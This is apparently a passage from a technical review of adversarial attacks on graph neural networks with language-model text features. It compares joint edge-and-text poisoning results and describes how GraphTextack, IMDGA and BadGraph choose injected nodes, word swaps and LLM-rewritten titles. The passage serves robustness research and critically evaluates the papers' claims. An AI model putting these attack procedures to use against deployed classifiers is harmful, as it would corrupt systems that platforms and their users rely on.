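| | TAPE | 3.72 | −0.81 | 2.91 | 3.34 |
| | E5-Large | 3.81 | 1.03 | 4.84 | 4.09 |
| tape-arxiv23 | Shallow | 6.69 | 4.58 | 11.27 | 8.61 |
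| | TAPE | 3.14 | 3.14 | 6.28 | 5.76 |
| | E5-Large | 3.04 | 3.39 | 6.43 | 7.61 |

On PubMed, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 3.3 points with E5-Large and 2.3 with TAPE, but by almost nothing with shallow embeddings. On Cora, the joint loss with E5-Large is smaller than the sum, and the joint attack with TAPE does less damage than Metattack alone. On tape-arxiv23, the joint loss with shallow embeddings is 2.7 points below the sum.

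Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. Each comparison of a joint loss with a sum uses four accuracies. If single runs vary by about one point, as assumed earlier, and each accuracy averages five independent runs, the standard error of the comparison is $2/\sqrt5\approx0.9$ points. Differences below about 1.8 points could easily be chance, and only the two large excesses on PubMed and the shortfall on tape-arxiv23 exceed that.

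Ma and colleagues conclude that the combined attack is more effective than either type alone. That is true in most of their tests, but the combined attacker has two budgets, one for edges and one for text. A fairer test would allow it fewer false edges to offset the text edits. They also report that MAYA is generally the best text attack to combine with a structural attack. This holds on PubMed and tape-arxiv23, but on Cora, BERT-Attack did more damage than MAYA in seven of nine combinations.

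### Does reliance on text become a weakness?

On PubMed, attacking text as well as edges partly removed E5-Large's advantage over shallow embeddings. Under Metattack alone, E5-Large had an RDA of 9.0%, compared with 14.0% for shallow embeddings. When MAYA was added, E5-Large's RDA rose to 17.2%, above the 14.9% for shallow embeddings. E5-Large was still more accurate, but its lead shrank from 10.6 points to 3.7. On the other three datasets, E5-Large kept the lower RDA under the same joint attack.

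The earlier margin model can explain much of the extra damage without any special interaction between edges and text. In that model, accuracy is $\Phi(z)$, where $z$ is the average distance from the boundary in standard deviations. E5-Large's clean accuracy on PubMed corresponds to $z=1.480$. Metattack reduces $z$ by 0.456 and MAYA by 0.268. If the reductions simply add up, the joint attack leaves

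$$z=1.480-0.456-0.268=0.756,\qquad \Phi(0.756)\approx77.5\%.$$

The measured accuracy was 77.1%. For DICE combined with MAYA, the same calculation predicts 78.5%, which matches the measured accuracy. The first attack moves nodes closer to the decision boundary, so the second pushes more of them across it than it would alone.

This explanation fails for BERT-Attack. With E5-Large on PubMed, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on clean edges but by 3.1 points on edges that Metattack had already poisoned. The margin calculation predicts an accuracy of 84.2% under both attacks, but the measured accuracy was 81.7%. One possible reason is that Metattack mostly joins training nodes to test nodes. Each of these false edges adds an edited training text to the average that the GCN uses to classify a test node.

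Ma and colleagues ran the combined attack only on GCNs, but GraphSAGE would be a useful further test. With E5-Large on PubMed, GraphSAGE lost 0.2 points under Metattack and 5.3 under MAYA. A joint loss much larger than the sum of these, 5.5 points, would mean that false edges make text edits more harmful even in a network that barely responds to false edges alone.

### Attacks that choose edges and text together

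Ma and colleagues suggest a coordinated attack in which the attacker repeatedly picks the edge or text change that most increases a surrogate model's loss. They did not test it, but three other groups have built attacks that change both edges and text. The attack in *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) adds new nodes to the graph. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents IMDGA, which replaces words and removes edges. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BadGraph, in which a language model chooses the edges and rewrites the text.

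| Attack | When it acts | What the attacker needs | What the attacker changes | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTextack | Before training | The graph and many queries to a trained model | New nodes equal to 1–5% of the graph, with their links | OFA, and a GCN with E5-Large features |
| IMDGA | After training | The graph, texts, labels and the model's class probabilities | Influential words and edges | GNNs with language-model features |
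| BadGraph | After training | The graph and texts, and a language model of the attacker's own | One edge added, one removed and one text rewritten per target | GNNs, and language models that classify nodes |

All three groups call their attacks black-box, meaning that the attacker cannot see the victim's architecture or parameters. But GraphTextack and IMDGA depend on the victim's outputs, while BadGraph does not query the victim.

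### Injecting nodes instead of editing them

Metattack can add a link between any two papers, including two that the attacker has nothing to do with. An attacker who injects nodes leaves the existing graph alone and adds rows to it:

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A&B^{T}\\B&C\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\X_{\text{new}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original links $A$ and features $X$ stay the same. $B$ contains the links from new nodes to old ones, $C$ contains the links among new nodes, and $X_{\text{new}}$ contains the new nodes' features.

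This restriction fits many platforms. A seller can list new products and buy them together with popular ones, but cannot rewrite a competitor's description or erase its sales history. An author can upload a paper that cites others, but cannot add references to papers already in print. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra give these as their reasons for studying injection. They perhaps overstate the difference between injection and editing, since a seller can usually edit their own listings, and editing attacks are unrealistic only where they change other people's.

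An attacker who injects nodes cannot remove true links, and each false link connects to only one existing node, whereas a false link between two existing nodes affects both. But the attacker controls everything about the new node, including its text. The new node can also carry information between existing ones. If a fake paper cites two unrelated papers, a two-layer GCN passes information from one to the other through it.

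The direction of the edges also matters. A fake paper can affect the papers it cites only if the GNN passes information from the citing paper to the cited one. Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected, which allows this. If a network passed information only from cited papers to citing ones, it would not use the fake paper when classifying other papers unless a real paper cited it. A labelled fake paper could still affect training, however.

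A budget in nodes also needs converting before one can compare it with a budget in edges. If the new nodes have as many links as the average existing node, adding a share $r$ of the $N$ nodes creates

$$rN\times\frac{2E}{N}=2rE$$

links. A 5% injection into Cora therefore means 135 fake papers and about 540 false citations, or 10% of the original number.

### How GraphTextack searches

Even a single fake paper with four links allows about 16 trillion combinations of links and class on Cora. GraphTextack explores them with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate solutions, combines the best ones and makes random changes. For each new node, the search goes as follows:

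1. Create 30 random candidates. Each consists of a list of existing nodes to link to and a class from which to draw the new node's features. The number of links comes from the graph's own degree distribution.
2. Add each candidate to the graph on trial and query the victim model.
3. Score the candidate by how much it changes the model's confidence within two links of the new node, and by the new node's PageRank.
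4. Keep the best candidates and combine pairs of them. A combined candidate takes some links from each parent and the class from one of them.
5. Change some links or classes at random, and repeat for up to 50 generations.
6. Add the best candidate permanently and start again for the next node.

The score in step 3 is

$$\alpha D+\beta P,\qquad\text{where } D=\frac1n\sum_{u=1}^{n}\big|c_u^{\text{after}}-c_u^{\text{before}}\big|.$$

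The sum runs over the $n$ nodes within two links of the new node, and $c_u$ is the model's highest class probability for node $u$, before or after the injection. $P$ is the new node's PageRank, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Because of the absolute value, a fake node that makes the model more confident in correct answers scores as high as one that makes it less confident by the same amount.

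The score also measures how an already trained model responds to the poisoned graph, not what a model would learn from it. Like Nettack, GraphTextack skips the inner level of the poisoning problem, which is training a model on each candidate graph, and checks whether this shortcut worked by retraining at the end.

The attacker gives each fake node features sampled from real nodes of the chosen class. Every sampled vector already belongs to a real text, so the attacker does not have to write new text or find a text that matches an arbitrary vector. On a real site, though, the attacker would have to either copy an existing description exactly, which would be easy to detect, or find one with nearly the same embedding.

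Querying the model is another practical difficulty. With 30 candidates and 50 generations, the attacker evaluates up to 1,500 trial nodes for each node added, or about 200,000 for a 5% injection into Cora. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra note that the attacker can store results to avoid repeating queries. But a seller normally gets no prediction for an unlisted product, so each trial might require publishing a fake product, buying it alongside others and waiting for the site to classify it.

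### Does GraphTextack gain from changing both?

The table gives the accuracy (%) of a GCN with E5-Large features after the strongest attack of each kind. Text attacks edit existing texts, PRBCD changes existing edges at a 5% budget, and injection attacks add 5% more nodes.

| Dataset | No attack | Best text attack | PRBCD | Best other injection attack | GraphTextack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.98 | 73.37 | 73.62 | 55.11 | 55.64 |
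| PubMed | 80.03 | 73.06 | 65.22 | 59.33 | 58.71 |
| WikiCS | 76.44 | 74.79 | 67.92 | 65.04 | 64.89 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 69.53 | 67.33 | 66.04 | 56.65 | 56.46 |
| ogbn-products (sample) | 82.86 | 79.44 | 75.46 | 72.68 | 72.85 |

GraphTextack does far more damage than the text attacks or PRBCD. On Cora, the GCN loses 24 points under GraphTextack, compared with 6 to 7 under the other attacks. The comparison with PRBCD is uneven because GraphTextack's 5% injection adds about twice as many false links as PRBCD's 5% edge budget allows.

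For PubMed, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra give the GCN's clean accuracy as 80.03% in this comparison but 74.38% in their separate test of single-mode attacks. Accuracy under the text attack is 73.06% in both, so the attack may have lowered it by only 1.3 points, not 7.

On every dataset, the best of the other injection attacks comes within 0.7 points of GraphTextack at this budget. WTGIA slightly beats it on Cora and ogbn-products. On ogbn-arxiv, the closest attack is TDGIA, which optimises only the links and takes its features from existing nodes. Most of GraphTextack's advantage over single-mode attacks may therefore come from adding nodes rather than from choosing links and text together. Across all budgets, GraphTextack produces the lowest accuracy in 14 of 25 comparisons on this GCN and in 12 of 15 on OFA.

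Choosing the links well matters on some datasets. On Cora, fake papers that linked preferentially to well-connected papers lowered the GCN's accuracy only to 77.0%. On ogbn-products, the same simple method lowered it to 74.6%, within two points of the result with GraphTextack.

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra also tested their search with parts removed. With OFA on WikiCS and a 5% budget, removing the confidence term raised accuracy after the attack from 61.4% to 66.8%, while removing PageRank raised it only to 62.0%. They did not test a version that optimised the links but assigned the class at random, a comparison that would have measured the value of choosing both.

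Their theoretical argument for joint attacks does not settle the matter either. They approximate the loss of accuracy as

$$L_E d_E+L_X d_X+\gamma\,d_E d_X,$$

where $d_E$ and $d_X$ are the sizes of the changes to edges and features, $L_E$ and $L_X$ are the model's sensitivities, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the interaction. They assume that $\gamma$ is positive, so the extra damage from a joint attack is an assumption and not a result. The measurements on tape-arxiv23 with shallow embeddings suggest a negative $\gamma$ in at least one case.

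They also claim that a joint attack is always better for a fixed total budget $d_E+d_X=b$. By their formula, this is true only if $\gamma b>|L_E-L_X|$. With $L_E=3$ and $L_X=\gamma=b=1$, using the whole budget on edges gives a loss of 3, while an even split gives 2.25. An attacker with a small budget may do better by using it all on the more sensitive input.

### Joint attacks on trained models

IMDGA changes existing nodes after the model is trained. Fan and colleagues chose this setting because they think attackers often cannot reach the training data. The attacker first measures each word's Shapley value, which is the word's average effect on the prediction over all combinations of the other words. This effect includes the predictions for the node's neighbours, so a word can score highly because it influences those predictions. A text of 150 words has far too many combinations to test,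 so a practical attack has to approximate the values.

A masked language model, which fills gaps in text, then suggests replacements for the most influential words. The attacker favours replacements that narrow the gap between the classifier's two most likely classes, both at the node and at its neighbours. Finally, the attacker removes edges that support the right class. Fan and colleagues report higher success rates than existing attacks. But they match the masked model to the victim's encoder, so the attacker must know something about that encoder. The transfer tests with TextFooler suggest that a wrong guess about the encoder could make the word replacements much less effective.

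BadGraph coordinates the two changes more directly. The attacker uses their own GNN to list the papers least similar to each target paper. A language model picks the least related paper on the list as a new neighbour and removes the link to the most closely related existing neighbour. It then rewrites the target's title to include a keyword from the new neighbour's title, so that the false link and the new title point to the same wrong class.

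This coordination seems to strengthen the attack. For a GCN with TF-IDF features, Chen, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.48% without an attack, 84.15% with only the text changed, 78.67% with only the edges changed and 71.33% with both. The separate losses add up to 8.1 points, but the joint loss is 14.2. The margin calculation that worked for MAYA predicts an accuracy of 77.0% under the joint attack, so a shrinking margin explains only a small part of the extra damage. Joint attacks can evidently harm models with shallow features as well.

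The paper's headline performance drop of up to 76.3% comes from DeepSeek, a large language model, classifying Cora papers itself, while the GCN's relative drop in the example above is 16.6%. Some of the changed predictions may also be correct for the altered papers, because BadGraph's instructions are to write a new title that fits the other class.
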